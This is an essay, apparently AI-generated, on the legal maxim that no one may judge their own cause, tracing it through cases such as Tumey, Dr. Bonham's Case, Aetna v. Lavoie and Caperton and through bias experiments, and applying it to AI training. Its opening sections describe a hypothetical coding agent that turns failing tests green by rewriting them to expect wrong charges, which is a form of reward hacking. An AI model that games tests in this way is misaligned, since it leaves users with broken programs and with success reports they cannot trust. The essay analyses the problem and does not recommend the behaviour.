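# No one a judge in their own cause: interested interpreters in law and in AI

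## What does it mean to judge one's own cause, and how could an AI system do it?

*Nemo iudex in causa sua*, Latin for "no one is a judge in his own cause", is a maxim of Roman and English law. It means that a person who stands to gain or lose by a decision should not make it. Lawyers apply it mainly to judges, but also to arbitrators, officials and professional bodies. Much of a judge's work is deciding what rules mean, so the maxim also bears on who may interpret a rule. A similar question now arises about AI systems, because people train them by scoring what they do, and a system often has to decide what its instructions mean before it can act.

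In the 1920s the mayor of North College Hill, an Ohio village, also sat as judge in liquor cases. He collected $12 in costs when he convicted a defendant and nothing when he acquitted. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a conviction from his court because a judge with a direct financial interest in convicting denies the defendant due process.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and edits programs, to "make the tests pass". The tests are short programs that run the user's delivery-charge program on sample orders and compare its answers with the right ones. A test shows green when the answers match and red when they don't, and three tests are red. The agent can read the request as asking it to find and repair the fault in the program, or as asking it to turn the tests green. The quickest way to turn them green may be to rewrite them so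 that they expect the wrong charges. Both readings fit the user's words, but only the repair leaves the user with a program that charges customers correctly. If the agent's developers trained it by scoring it for green tests and never checked how the tests had turned green, the rewrite scores as well as the repair, and it scores better when the fault is hard to find.

The mayor was mostly deciding a question of fact, whether the defendant had possessed liquor, while the agent is deciding what a sentence means. The older legal sources cover both kinds of decision.

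### Who writes, who reads, who gains

A judgment takes three people, a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge, and nobody may be two of them at once. Yale (1974), in *Iudex in Propria Causa*, finds this idea in the earliest writers on English law. For disputes about meaning, it helps to distinguish four roles instead: writing the rule, making the first reading, making the final reading, and gaining from the reading that prevails. The first reader has to act under the rule before anybody has ruled on it, and the final reader can overrule the first.

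One person can often hold two of these roles without harm. A taxpayer filling in a return is the first to read the tax statute, and she gains if her reading lowers her tax. People accept this because she could hardly ask a court about every line, and a tribunal with no stake in her refund can correct her afterwards. The problem arises when the person who gains also makes the final reading.

Courts have disagreed about how far the possibility of later correction excuses an interested decision-maker. Ohio once paid its county auditors a 4 per cent fee for adding omitted property to the tax list, a job that required investigation and something close to judging. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted, Ohio's own court upheld the fee, partly because the auditor's decision was not final and an owner could have a court consider the whole matter afresh. A federal court in Ohio reached the opposite conclusion.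 On the Ohio court's view, an interested person may decide first as long as someone else can start again from the beginning. The federal decision suggests that this safeguard may not be enough, and one reason is that not every owner will go to the trouble of a lawsuit.

### Why a rule needs a reader at all

None of this would matter if people could write rules that settled every case in advance. They can't, because words are vague at the edges and cases turn up that the drafter never thought of. The most famous English decision on the maxim grew out of this sort of difficulty.

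Thomas Bonham, a doctor of medicine from Cambridge, practised in London without a licence from the College of Physicians. The College's censors, four officers who policed the profession, examined him, found him unfit and fined him 100 shillings. He kept practising and told them that they had no authority over a university doctor, and they sent him to prison. He then sued for false imprisonment. Sir Edward Coke, the chief justice who heard the suit, later published an account of it, *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610). According to it, the outcome depended on two neighbouring clauses of the College's royal charter, which Parliament had confirmed. The licensing clause set a penalty of 100 shillings for each month of unlicensed practice in London. The malpractice clause let the censors punish physicians for "not well executing" their art, by fines, imprisonment and other suitable means. The dispute was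 over whether the censors could use the prison power in the malpractice clause against a man whose offence was that he had no licence.

The censors thought they could imprison a man for practising without a licence. Coke and two fellow judges disagreed and gave five reasons, some of which concerned the statute's purpose. They reasoned that bad treatment hurts the patient's body, so it makes sense to punish the offender in his own body, but a man who treats patients well without a licence does them no harm. Coke argued that the drafters penalised only practice that lasted a month because they had never meant to keep out the country physicians whom gentlemen sent for when they fell ill on a visit to London. The judges also objected that the censors' reading would punish a man twice for one offence.

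The maxim was Coke's fourth reason. The censors could not be "Judges, Ministers, and parties" at once, yet they passed sentence, issued the summons, and had half the forfeited money come to their side. Coke used the maxim as an argument about what the charter meant. One of its two possible readings would have made the College the judge of a cause in which it took a share of the proceeds, and that counted against the reading. The College itself had chosen that reading, which gave it more power over unlicensed rivals.

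The coding instruction has both defects on a small scale. The word "pass" is vague about how the tests should be made to pass, and the user may not have foreseen that a test could itself be wrong. If the firm changed its prices last month and one test still expects the old price, the user would want that test rewritten. A rule against ever changing the tests would therefore fail too, so somebody has to interpret the instruction in light of its purpose.

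### From the Codex to Madison

The Roman source of the maxim covers interpreting as well as judging. In the 370s the emperors Valens, Gratian and Valentinian decreed that no one should judge his own case "or interpret the law for himself", in the wording of Scott (1932), *The Enactments of Justinian*. Justinian's lawyers included the decree in his Codex, a collection of imperial laws, in the sixth century. The decree may have begun as a narrower rule. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule 2012), an essay that attacks the maxim as a half-truth, reports an editor's observation that an older Roman collection seems to have derived the decree from the rule that nobody may testify on his own behalf.

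English lawyers treated the rule against judging one's own cause as a requirement of reason. Orth (2023), in *The Right to an Impartial Judge and "Involuntary Recusal"*, retells an example from the fifteenth-century judge Sir Thomas Littleton. The custom of a certain manor let the lord seize cattle that strayed onto his land and keep them until their owner paid whatever the lord said the damage was worth. The lord could demand a hundred pounds for a halfpenny's worth of trampled grass. Littleton held that the custom was against reason and therefore not law.

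Coke went further in Bonham's case and wrote that the common law would treat an act of Parliament against common right and reason as void. That view did not last in England. Shortly before the American Revolution, Sir William Blackstone wrote that if Parliament plainly provided that a man should try his own causes, no court could stop it. In the United States, as Orth explains, the Supreme Court held in *Tumey* that the constitutional guarantee of due process includes the right to an impartial judge, so an ordinary statute cannot take that right away.

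By then the maxim had also spread beyond courts. Madison, in *The Federalist 10* (1787), one of the essays written to win support for the new American constitution, argued that legislators are parties to the causes they decide. When they vote on a law about private debts, the creditors are on one side and the debtors on the other, and the larger group wins. In terms of the four roles, Madison worried about people who write a rule and also gain by it, while Coke worried about people who gain by a rule and also have the last word on its meaning. Vermeule calls Madison's use of the maxim at least doubly metaphorical, since legislators are not judges and their interest in a bill is usually indirect. Applying the maxim to a computer program extends it further, and whether that extension is justified depends on why people accepted the maxim in the first place.

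### Accuracy and fairness

Vermeule distinguishes arguments from accuracy and arguments from fairness, and points to a passage of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) that contains both.

The accuracy argument is that interested judges get more cases wrong. Madison wrote that a man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". A corrupt judge knows the right answer and gives another, while a biased judge believes he is being fair. Littleton's lord could have been either. Bias is harder to deal with, because an oath or a good character does little against an error the judge cannot see.

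The fairness argument holds even when the judge makes no error. Hobbes supposed a man perfectly fit to arbitrate his own dispute and still refused to let him. Equity gives each side the same benefit, so if one party may judge, the other may too, and the dispute remains unresolved. He extended this to an arbitrator who is not a party but visibly stands to get profit, honour or pleasure from one side's victory. Such a man, he wrote, has taken "an unavoidable bribe, yet a bribe", and nobody is obliged to trust him. Even if he decides correctly, the loser has no good reason to believe it.

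Usually the two arguments recommend the same thing, but a procedure can satisfy either one and fail the other. Suppose a mayor who is paid only when he convicts would have convicted exactly the same people on a fixed salary. His interest has caused no mistakes, but each defendant still has grounds for complaint. The U.S. Supreme Court was willing to believe that such mayors existed, but held that their honour did not cure the defect in the procedure. Conversely, a coin toss treats both parties alike but is wrong half the time. Bonham's examination is a more realistic example. Judges of the Court of Common Pleas had no stake in whether he knew his medicine, but they were surely worse placed than four physicians to find out.

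Court decisions seldom show whether the rule against judging one's own cause rests on accuracy or fairness. The Supreme Court asked whether a procedure would tempt the average man as judge. One can read that as a point about accuracy, because nobody can inspect the conscience of each mayor who sits as judge, so the rule has to suit ordinary mayors. An English court held in 1845 that one interested judge on a bench invalidates the decision even when a disinterested majority agrees with it. That seems to rest on fairness alone, since the outcome would have been the same without his vote. But Orth reports that North Carolina's highest court has defended a similar rule on the ground that nobody can measure how much one member influences the rest, which is an argument about accuracy.

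The accuracy argument applies to a coding agent almost unchanged, and experiments can test whether a stake in one reading makes the agent choose that reading more often than it should. The fairness argument is harder to apply, because Hobbes's point about equal benefit assumes two parties with an equal claim to judge, which a user and her software don't have. His point about the bribe fits better. If a user knows that the agent's score went up whenever the tests passed, however it got them to pass, she has little reason to take a report of passing tests as proof that her program works, even when it does.

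### What a trained system stands to gain

To see where the stake comes from, one has to distinguish between what people want from a system and what they can measure. The objective is what its designers or users intend it to achieve, in this case a program that charges customers correctly. Developers cannot train a system directly on an intention, so they use a reward, which is a score for what the system produced. The reward stands in for the objective and can be a poor substitute. The grader, which assigns the score, may be a person, a second AI model, or a simple program that runs the tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts tasks many times, the grader scores the attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour like the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely.

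A reader has an interest, in the sense that matters here, if a different answer in the same case would change the reader's payment. The mayor of North College Hill received $12 if he convicted and nothing if he acquitted. A judge on a salary is paid the same either way. Orth notes that North Carolina's constitution forbids making a judge's pay depend on his decision. A year after *Tumey*, in *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), Chief Justice Taft let stand a conviction by another Ohio mayor, whose salary was the same whether he convicted or acquitted.

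Whether the agent has a stake in its choice depends on the grader and the task. If the grader simply runs the tests and the fault is easy, repairing the code and rewriting the tests both score 1, so the agent has no more stake in the choice than a salaried judge has in a ruling. If the agent cannot find the fault, its attempted repair scores 0, while rewriting the tests still scores 1. A grader that noticed altered tests and marked them down would reverse the advantage. Developers therefore create the stake, often without meaning to, when they choose what to score.

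During training, the grader's score is final because nobody overrules it. If the grader checks only whether the tests pass, whoever can edit the tests controls the score. An agent that rewrites them therefore makes both the first interpretation of its task and, in effect, the final one, which is roughly the position that the censors of the College of Physicians claimed for themselves.

The claim to test is that a judge's pay does not depend on the reading he chooses, while a trained system's reward can. However, "gain" means less for the system than for the mayor. The mayor could spend his $12, while a reward is a number that an algorithm uses to change the system, which may have no information about that number. In addition, the mayor had an interest whether or not it ever swayed him. For a person or a trained system, it takes separate evidence to show that a stake in the answer changes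 the answer given.

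## What counts as an interest, and what does law do about it?

Courts act on a judge's stake in a case without waiting for evidence that it changed the judge's mind, so it matters a great deal which stakes count. The easiest to recognise is money the judge will receive if one side wins. The case law also covers stakes that are harder to see and much harder to measure.

### Money for the judge

Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, held several thousand pounds' worth of shares in the Grand Junction Canal company when he ruled for it in a long dispute with a landowner named Dimes. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set his decree aside. Lord Campbell said that nobody could suppose the shares had influenced Cottenham in the remotest degree, but that the maxim that no one should be a judge in their own cause had to be held sacred.

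The mayor of North College Hill, in *Tumey*, received fees instead of holding shares. He got $12 for each conviction, which came to $696.35 in under eight months, on top of his salary. Ohio's lawyers argued that such fees were too small to sway anyone. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that a stake could be too small to matter, and cited a South Carolina case about a city judge in Charleston who could impose fines of up to $20. The fines went to the city, of which he was one member among many thousands, and the South Carolina court remarked that even an eminent calculator would struggle to work out his share. But the Supreme Court did not consider the mayor's fees, about $100 a month, too small to matter. Older English law had been stricter. An order by two justices of the peace to remove a pauper from a parish was invalid if either justice lived there, because he paid the local tax that supported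 the poor.

### Money for the village

The mayor also had a second interest, in the village's finances, which *Tumey* treated as a separate reason for reversal. North College Hill had 1,104 inhabitants, and its liquor court collected more than $20,000 in fines in the same months. Part of the money paid for village improvements. When a majority of voters petitioned against the arrangement, the mayor answered that he would keep the court running if the village needed the money and would otherwise stop.

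*Ward v. Monroeville* (1972) involved only that second interest. The mayor of Monroeville, another Ohio village, fined a motorist $50 for each of two traffic offences and kept none of the money. But he was responsible for the village's finances, and between 1964 and 1968 his court supplied 37 to 51 per cent of the village's yearly revenue. When a new state law threatened that income, the village hired a management consultant. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a mayor in this position might be tempted to keep the court's revenue high, and reversed the convictions. It distinguished the salaried mayor in *Dugan*, who shared power with four other commissioners and a city manager, so his connection with the city's finances was remote.

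Ohio also argued that the motorist could have had a completely new trial before another court. A similar argument had once saved the fees of Ohio's county auditors, but it failed here. The majority saw no sign that the chance of a reversal would weaken the mayor's incentive to convict, and held that a defendant should have a neutral judge "in the first instance". Justice White dissented. He wrote that striking down the whole system required assuming that mayors would break their oaths in every case, or at least often enough to justify a blanket rule, and he was unwilling to assume either.

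### A stake in what the law means

In all these cases the judge or his village gained from the result. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Aetna Life Insurance Co. v. Lavoie* (1986) concerned a judge who gained from the legal rule he laid down in deciding a case.

Margaret Lavoie spent 23 days in an Alabama hospital, and the bill came to $3,028.25. Her insurer, Aetna, offered $1,650.22. She and her husband sued for the rest and for punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant beyond compensating the plaintiff, alleging that Aetna had refused a valid claim in bad faith. A jury awarded $3.5 million. In December 1984 the Alabama Supreme Court upheld the award by five votes to four, in an unsigned opinion. Aetna later learned that Justice Embry had written the opinion over eight or nine months while he was suing another insurer, Blue Cross, for bad-faith refusal to pay and seeking punitive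 damages.

None of the Lavoies' money would go to Embry. But the Alabama Supreme Court's decisions bind every other court in the state, including the one that was hearing his lawsuit, and the Lavoie opinion settled three points that his lawsuit also raised:

- **Partial payment.** The Alabama court had earlier treated an insurer's payment of part of a claim as evidence of good faith. It now held that a policyholder could sue for bad faith even so. Embry's own complaint was partly about claims that Blue Cross had paid only in part.
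- **Strength of the underlying claim.** A judge directs a verdict when the evidence is too one-sided to need a jury. The court held that a policyholder could win on bad faith without having had so strong a claim to the insurance money itself. Embry's suit put the same point in issue.
- **Size of the award.** The largest punitive award that the court had previously upheld was $100,000, cut down from $1.1 million. By letting $3.5 million stand, it raised the amount that Blue Cross had to fear.

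Blue Cross settled soon after Aetna's case was decided, and Embry received $30,000, which he called "a tidy sum".

A judge with a stake in what a rule means gains most from ruling on it when the rule leaves the most for the judge to decide. Embry's vote helped him so much because the law was unsettled. The Alabama court had described this kind of claim as in "the embryonic stage", and the U.S. justices observed that Embry had "quite possibly made new law" rather than merely applying established law. If earlier decisions had already answered all three questions in policyholders' favour, he would still have wanted to win his own lawsuit, but a ruling against Aetna would have improved his chances much less.

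The Court declined to decide whether the Alabama opinion had changed the law or only clarified it, and held that Embry had acted as a judge in his own case either way. This matters for interpretation because judges often disagree about whether they are changing the law or clarifying it. A judge's sincere belief that he is only reporting what the old cases meant does not exempt him from the rule against judging his own case.

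The decision also set limits on disqualification. Embry's dislike of insurers was not enough to disqualify him. He had testified to having trouble getting claims processed "For years and years", but the Court thought many policyholders would say much the same. The Court also did not disqualify his colleagues on the Alabama court, although he had sued on behalf of all state employees in the Blue Cross plan, which apparently included them. No court had yet approved the class action when they refused to reconsider Aetna's case, so any gain to them was speculative. Aetna's argument could have disqualified every judge in Alabama, and then the rule of necessity, which lets an interested judge sit when no other is available, might have allowed them all to hear the case anyway.

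Some such limit is unavoidable because judges pay taxes and buy insurance like everyone else, so many readings of the law will eventually cost or save them money. Embry differed from other judges because he had a pending lawsuit of his own that raised the same issues.

### Gratitude and loyalty

In 2002 a West Virginia jury found that the coal company A. T. Massey had ruined Hugh Caperton's businesses by fraud and other wrongs, and awarded him and his companies $50 million. Before the appeal, the state held an election for a seat on its highest court. Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, gave $1,000 to the campaign of Brent Benjamin, a lawyer, and almost $2.5 million to a group that supported Benjamin and opposed the sitting justice. He also spent just over $500,000 on his own advertising and mailings. In total, he spent three times as much as Benjamin's own committee. Benjamin won with 53.3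 per cent of the vote. He then twice joined three-to-two majorities that threw out the verdict against Massey.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), Caperton argued that Benjamin would feel a debt of gratitude to Blankenship, though nobody alleged a bargain and Benjamin stood to receive nothing from the appeal. Five justices held that Benjamin should have withdrawn because the probability of actual bias was too high. They considered the size of Blankenship's spending relative to everyone else's, its apparent effect on the vote, and its timing, since anyone could foresee that the winner would hear Massey's appeal. They reasoned that letting a party choose the judge raises fears similar to those raised by letting a party judge its own case.

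Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting for four, listed 40 questions that the majority had left open, including how much money is too much, how long gratitude lasts, and whether a judge feels a "debt of hostility" towards people who spent money to defeat him. He also noted that Benjamin's campaign had controlled only the $1,000. The majority replied that the facts were extreme and that such cases would be rare. Roberts answered that every future litigant would claim to have the most extreme case yet. He had a point about workability. A judge's gratitude can't be looked up like the value of a share, so the majority had to infer it from the size and timing of someone else's spending.

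The judge's interest in the Pinochet case was not financial. In November 1998 five judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three to two that Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former head of state, was not immune from extradition proceedings. The human rights organisation Amnesty International had joined the case to argue for extradition. Lord Hoffmann, one of the majority, was a director of a charity that Amnesty wholly controlled, according to *UK: Pinochet round two* by Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe. He was also the charity's chairman, both posts were unpaid, and nobody had told the parties about the connection, according to the law report of *Regina v. Bow Street Metropolitan Stipendiary Magistrate* (1999).

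Five other law lords set the ruling aside. They held that the automatic disqualification that Cottenham's shares had triggered also applies to a judge who is actively promoting a cause together with one of the parties. Hoffmann was disqualified because he held office in a body closely tied to a party that was arguing for one result. They did not require every judge who supports a charity to avoid its cases.

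### Why courts do not ask whether the judge was biased

Benjamin wrote four opinions on why he should stay on the case. He had looked for bias in himself and found none. The majority in *Caperton* did not question his sincerity, but thought it irrelevant. A judge explaining a decision tries to identify the considerations that led to it, and sometimes discovers that the real one was something else, but he may also fail to discover it. An appeal court cannot check a search that happens in the judge's head, so a rule that depended on its result would give no protection against a judge who misreads his own motives.

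American courts therefore still apply the test from *Tumey*, asking whether the position would tempt the average judge, not whether it tempted the particular judge. English courts reached an objective test by another route. In *R v Sussex Justices* (1924), magistrates had convicted a motorist of dangerous driving after a collision. Their clerk, who went out with them when they considered the verdict, belonged to the firm of solicitors suing the motorist for damages over the same accident. The magistrates swore that they had not consulted him, and the High Court accepted this but quashed the conviction anyway. Lord Hewart, the chief justice, reasoned that justice must not only be done but must also be seen to be done, and lawyers have quoted him ever since.

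The modern English test, from the House of Lords' decision in *Porter v Magill* (2001), is whether a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias. Courts use it for connections that fall short of the automatic rule in *Dimes* and *Pinochet*. The observer is assumed to know the relevant facts, so a suspicion based on ignorance does not count.

The American and English tests usually give the same result, but the American test better fits the argument from accuracy, while the observer in the English test is closer to the position of Hobbes's losing party. Neither test requires a court to call a colleague dishonest, which helped when the colleague was the Lord Chancellor. But both will sometimes disqualify a judge who would have decided fairly.

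### A statute with a list

The constitutional rule is only a minimum, and legislatures may demand more. Federal judges in the United States swear to "administer justice without respect to persons", an oath set out in the U.S. Code's *Oaths of justices and judges*. The main federal statute on recusal, 28 U.S.C. § 455, covers magistrate judges, judges and Supreme Court justices.

Subsection (a) requires judges to withdraw from any proceeding in which their "impartiality might reasonably be questioned". Subsection (b) lists specific conflicts that also require withdrawal. Judges must withdraw if they have a personal bias about a party or personal knowledge of disputed facts, if they worked on the same matter in private practice, or if they took part in it as a government lawyer, adviser or witness. They must also withdraw if a close relative is a party, a lawyer or a likely witness in the case.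 The list also covers known financial interests of the judge, a spouse or a minor child living at home.

The U.S. Code defines a financial interest as ownership "however small". A judge with one share in a company that is party to a case must therefore withdraw, even if the share is worth very little. The constitutional cases allow trivial interests. The statute is stricter, probably because a fixed rule about shares is easy to follow. Judges can check a list of what they own, and nobody has to argue about how much would tempt them. The statute also directs judges to keep informed about their finances, so they cannot avoid the rule by not checking what they own.

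Congress relaxed the rule where it would disqualify too many judges. Owning part of a mutual fund does not count as an interest in the companies whose shares the fund holds, unless the judge helps manage the fund. Government bonds and policies with a mutual insurer, a company owned by its policyholders, count only if the case could substantially affect their value. "Any other interest" also counts only if the outcome could substantially affect it. A federal judge in Embry's position would probably have an interest of this last kind, because a pending lawsuit would not make the judge an owner of anything belonging to Aetna.

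Parties can waive an objection that rests only on the general standard, if the judge first discloses the facts on the record. They cannot waive an objection based on anything on the list. This protects litigants, because a lawyer may not feel free to refuse when a judge asks permission to keep a case. A judge who discovers a financial interest in a party after putting substantial time into a case may avoid disqualification by selling it, unless the outcome could substantially affect the interest.

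### What happens to the judgment

Section 455 sets no rule for what happens to a decision made by a judge who should have withdrawn. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this in *Liljeberg v. Health Services Acquisition Corp.* (1988). A federal judge had tried a case while he was a trustee of a university that stood to benefit from the result, but he had forgotten about the university's interest. The Court upheld the cancellation of his judgment. A breach of the statute does not always undo a judgment, however, because the Court told courts to weigh the risk of injustice to the parties, the risk of injustice in other cases and the damage to public confidence.

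The usual remedy for a serious conflict is to decide the case again without the interested judge, and the second decision often resembles the first. After the Lords set aside Cottenham's decree, they considered the merits themselves, and the canal company won again. A new panel of seven law lords reheard the Pinochet appeal and held by six to one that his extradition could proceed, though on far fewer charges. In 1987 the Alabama Supreme Court, which Embry had left, again upheld the verdict against Aetna, but only on condition that the damages were reduced. The judges' interests may still have done harm the first time, despite these similar results.

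English and North Carolina courts have treated one interested judge on a panel as enough to invalidate its decision. The U.S. Supreme Court was more cautious in *Aetna*, relying partly on the fact that Embry had cast the deciding vote. Justices Brennan and Blackmun thought this should make no difference, and Blackmun used the case itself to show why. Embry's account suggested that the first vote had gone in Aetna's favour and that he had begun writing a dissent, which became the opinion of the court after at least one colleague changed sides. If the dissent had persuaded two colleagues instead of one, Embry's vote would not have been decisive, but his influence would have been greater. The Court adopted Brennan and Blackmun's view in *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), holding that an interested judge's participation violates due process whether or not the vote was decisive.

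### Who decides whether the judge must go

All these tests are weakened by the fact that, in most American courts, the judge whose impartiality is in doubt is the first to apply them. When Aetna challenged the whole Alabama Supreme Court, each justice voted on his own recusal, and each voted to stay. In *Caperton*, Benjamin refused three times to withdraw. Two of his colleagues stepped aside, one after photographs appeared of him on holiday with Blankenship and the other apparently because he had criticised Blankenship in public. Benjamin, by then acting chief justice, chose their replacements. The majority noted that the only finder of fact on the question of his bias was "the one accused of bias".

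Defenders of the arrangement argue that judges know their own affairs, and that a quick ruling discourages lawyers from using recusal motions to get rid of a judge they dislike. In 2024 federal judge Chesler, who held a Liberty Mutual policy, refused to leave a case in which the insurer was a party. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Blasts Liberty Mutual in Declaring He Will Not Disqualify* (2024), he objected to the idea that judges must disclose every policy they hold with an insurer that appears before them. He may well have been right, and in the lower courts a party can appeal if the judge is wrong.

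A U.S. Supreme Court justice's decision to sit in a case cannot be appealed. In 1945 Justice Black voted with a five-to-four majority for a side whose lawyer was his former law partner. When the losing side objected, Justice Jackson wrote that the decision to sit had been Black's alone and that the Court had not endorsed it. In November 2023 the justices adopted a written code of conduct that repeats the statutory test of whether a justice's impartiality might reasonably be questioned, but the code leaves each justice to apply that test and creates no body to enforce it.

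Other courts have someone other than the challenged judge decide. At Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the remaining members rule on a challenge to a colleague without that colleague taking part. Law lords who had not sat with Hoffmann ruled on the challenge to him. When prosecutors in a North Carolina death-penalty case asked to remove Judge Gregory Weeks so that he could appear as a witness, a different judge refused the request. The federal system also does this in part. A separate statute moves a trial to another judge when a party files a timely and sufficient claim of personal bias, although the challenged judge normally decides whether the claim is sufficient.

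Colleagues are not perfect outsiders, since judges on a small court work together for years and may one day face a challenge themselves, but they do not have to judge their own motives. Defenders of the U.S. Supreme Court's practice point out that the Court has no substitute justices, so each recusal risks a tie. Alabama had dealt with that risk by allowing special justices to break ties. Even where no substitutes are available, the shortage is a reason to grant recusal sparingly, and the other eight justices could weigh that reason just as well as the challenged justice could.

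## Does a stake change how people read a rule?

The accuracy argument for removing interested judges depends on the claim that people with a stake in an answer tend to reach a different answer from people without one. Researchers have tested versions of that claim on students, negotiators and pollution auditors. Some subjects had to report facts, some had to say what would be fair, and others had to say what the words of a statute meant. The last task is the closest to Justice Embry's in *Aetna*.

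### One case file, two sides

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran a series of bargaining experiments based on one lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. They put students in pairs, randomly assigned one to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and gave both the same 27 pages of testimony and witness reports. A judge had read the same material and set an award. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle. If they failed, the defendant had to pay the judge's award, which neither student knew. Each side also lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal.

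Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award and named a fair settlement. A guess close to the true figure, $30,560, earned money or marks, so students had a reason not to slant their guesses. Yet Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that in their earlier experiments the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the defendants'.

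In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues varied when students learned their role, to test whether the gap arose while they read the file or later, as they prepared to bargain. Some students learned their role before opening the file, and others only just before bargaining began. The second group showed no self-serving bias, which is a systematic tendency to judge a matter in one's own favour, and settled more often. Both groups had the same money at stake when they bargained, so the difference seems to have come from reading the file as a party. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), a review of these studies, Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to selective evaluation of the information.

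Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers in a laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles before reading, but the difference was much smaller than in 1995. Self-serving weighing of the legal arguments explained all of it. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how credible rival hypotheses are given the data, favoured the hypothesis that when people learn their roles has no effect on settlement. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success. A more cautious conclusion is that the original study overstated the effect on settlement, perhaps by a lot.

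The students in these experiments disagreed about what was fair and what a judge would award on the evidence, and no rule's wording was in dispute. An older experiment by Messick and Sentis, which Babcock and colleagues describe, comes closer to a disagreement about a rule. Subjects heard that one person had worked seven hours for $25, and they had to name fair pay for someone who had worked ten. Those in the ten-hour worker's position named $35.24 on average, and those in the seven-hour worker's position named $30.29. Paying both workers the same hourly rate would give the ten-hour worker $35.71, and paying both the same total would give $25. Either could pass for equal treatment, and the subjects who would gain from the hourly rate came closer to it on average.

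Extra information may make such biases worse. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, studied negotiators who faced a costly strike if they failed to agree. Background information increased their bias about what was fair, presumably because it gave each side more to choose from. Strikes lasted longer when the parties were more biased.

### Reading a statute while wanting one side to win

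A federal statute lengthens the sentence of anyone who "uses" a firearm in relation to a drug trafficking offence. Does a drug dealer who offers to swap his gun for cocaine "use" it? In *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011) put questions like this one, adapted from U.S. Supreme Court cases, to more than 1,500 law students, most in their first semester. Each student said which side should win on policy alone, and which side had the better reading of the text, regardless of policy. Students gave both answers on a four-point scale from the defendant to the government.

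The researchers worded the question about the text in three ways. They asked some students which reading better fitted the text's ordinary meaning, others which better fitted what the drafters intended, and the rest which one ordinary readers of English would think fitted better.

The wording of the question mattered most in a case about a man who sold pornographic videotapes. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" shipped such material if a minor had taken part in making it, and the seller said he hadn't known that a performer was under 18. The parties disputed whether "knowingly" applied to the performer's age as well as to the shipping. Asked about ordinary meaning, 85 per cent of the students who strongly wanted the government to win chose its reading, against 11 per cent of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. When the question was about ordinary readers, the figures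 were 37 and 40 per cent.

In the four cases that Farnsworth and colleagues analysed in detail, each step on the preference scale went with about half a step on the reading scale when the question was about ordinary meaning or the drafters' intent, but only about a fifth of a step when it was about ordinary readers. The size of this reduction varied by case. Preferences had no detectable effect on answers about ordinary readers in the gun case, but they did affect those answers in a case about false statements and a civil case about experts' fees.

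Farnsworth and colleagues suggest that thinking about ordinary readers draws students' attention to the conventional meaning of the words, whereas they can easily imagine that a drafter shares their own good sense. A less encouraging explanation is that a student who answers the question about ordinary readers is describing other people, and may privately keep her own reading. The change of wording made the answers less partisan, but it may not have made them more accurate. The researchers concede that it is hard to check whether the students were right about ordinary readers, because real ordinary readers have policy preferences too.

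The study also did not assign preferences at random, so a student might have decided what the statute means and then come to prefer that result. The researchers think this unlikely, because students stated the same preferences whichever wording they received, while their readings changed with the wording.

### A preference without a stake

The law students had a preference about which side should win but no stake, because they had nothing to gain or lose by the answer. Embry had both a preference and a stake. He disliked insurers and had a lawsuit against one, but only the lawsuit disqualified him.

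Courts disqualify judges who have a stake in a case but mostly tolerate judges' views about policy, even though Farnsworth and colleagues found that policy views were tied to readings of statutes. This is probably because a court can usually find a judge who isn't suing an insurer but would struggle to find one with no opinions about crime.

A stake probably works at least partly by creating a preference, since people usually want the reading that pays them. If a wish about a stranger's prison sentence can affect how people read a rule, a wish about their own money probably can too. This is an inference, however, and a stake may not act like other preferences. It is easier to notice than a political leaning, so a conscientious person might try to correct for it. It can also lead someone to give an answer she knows is wrong, which a mild preference about a stranger's case seldom does.

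Babcock and colleagues randomly assigned people a stake but didn't give them a disputed text to interpret. Farnsworth and colleagues used a disputed text, but their readers had no stake in what it meant. An experiment that randomly assigned people to be paid for one reading of a statute or the other would fill this gap. Researchers have tried something similar with language models, whose rewards they can set as they like.

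### Auditors who depend on the plants they audit

The strongest evidence that a stake changes what people report comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Under a scheme the state's High Court introduced in 1996, plants with high pollution potential must hire an outside auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the plant's emissions and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports violations may lose the client.

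The scheme had formal safeguards. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the samples.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report an experiment they ran with the regulator, covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 randomly chosen plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233. Plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Staff from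 engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy as judged by these backchecks, with the more accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

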